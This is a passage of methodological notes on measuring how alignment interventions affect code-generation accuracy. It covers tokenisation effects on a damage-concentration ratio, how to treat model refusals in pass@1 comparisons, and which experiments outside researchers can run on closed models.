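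Tokenisation affects how concentrated the damage appears. One model may write `))):` as a single token and another as four. If one of those brackets is surplus, each model has one faulty token, but the second uses more tokens for the same code, which changes the share of tokens spared and therefore the ratio. Counting operators, names and brackets as the programming language defines them, instead of each model's tokens, makes models easier to compare.

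Refusals can distort every step because they lower pass@1 without damaging any code. A researcher should report them as part of the alignment tax, but calculate the concentration ratio only on tasks that the model attempts in every condition. If the researcher dropped refusals separately for each condition, the ratio would compare different sets of tasks.

Outside researchers can't run much of the protocol on closed models. They can't read or change the activations, so only the developer can run the steering experiments on a frontier model. At best, outsiders see the probabilities of a few top tokens. They can still compare pass rates on paired problems, sort the failures and, where the interface allows it, add logit biases.
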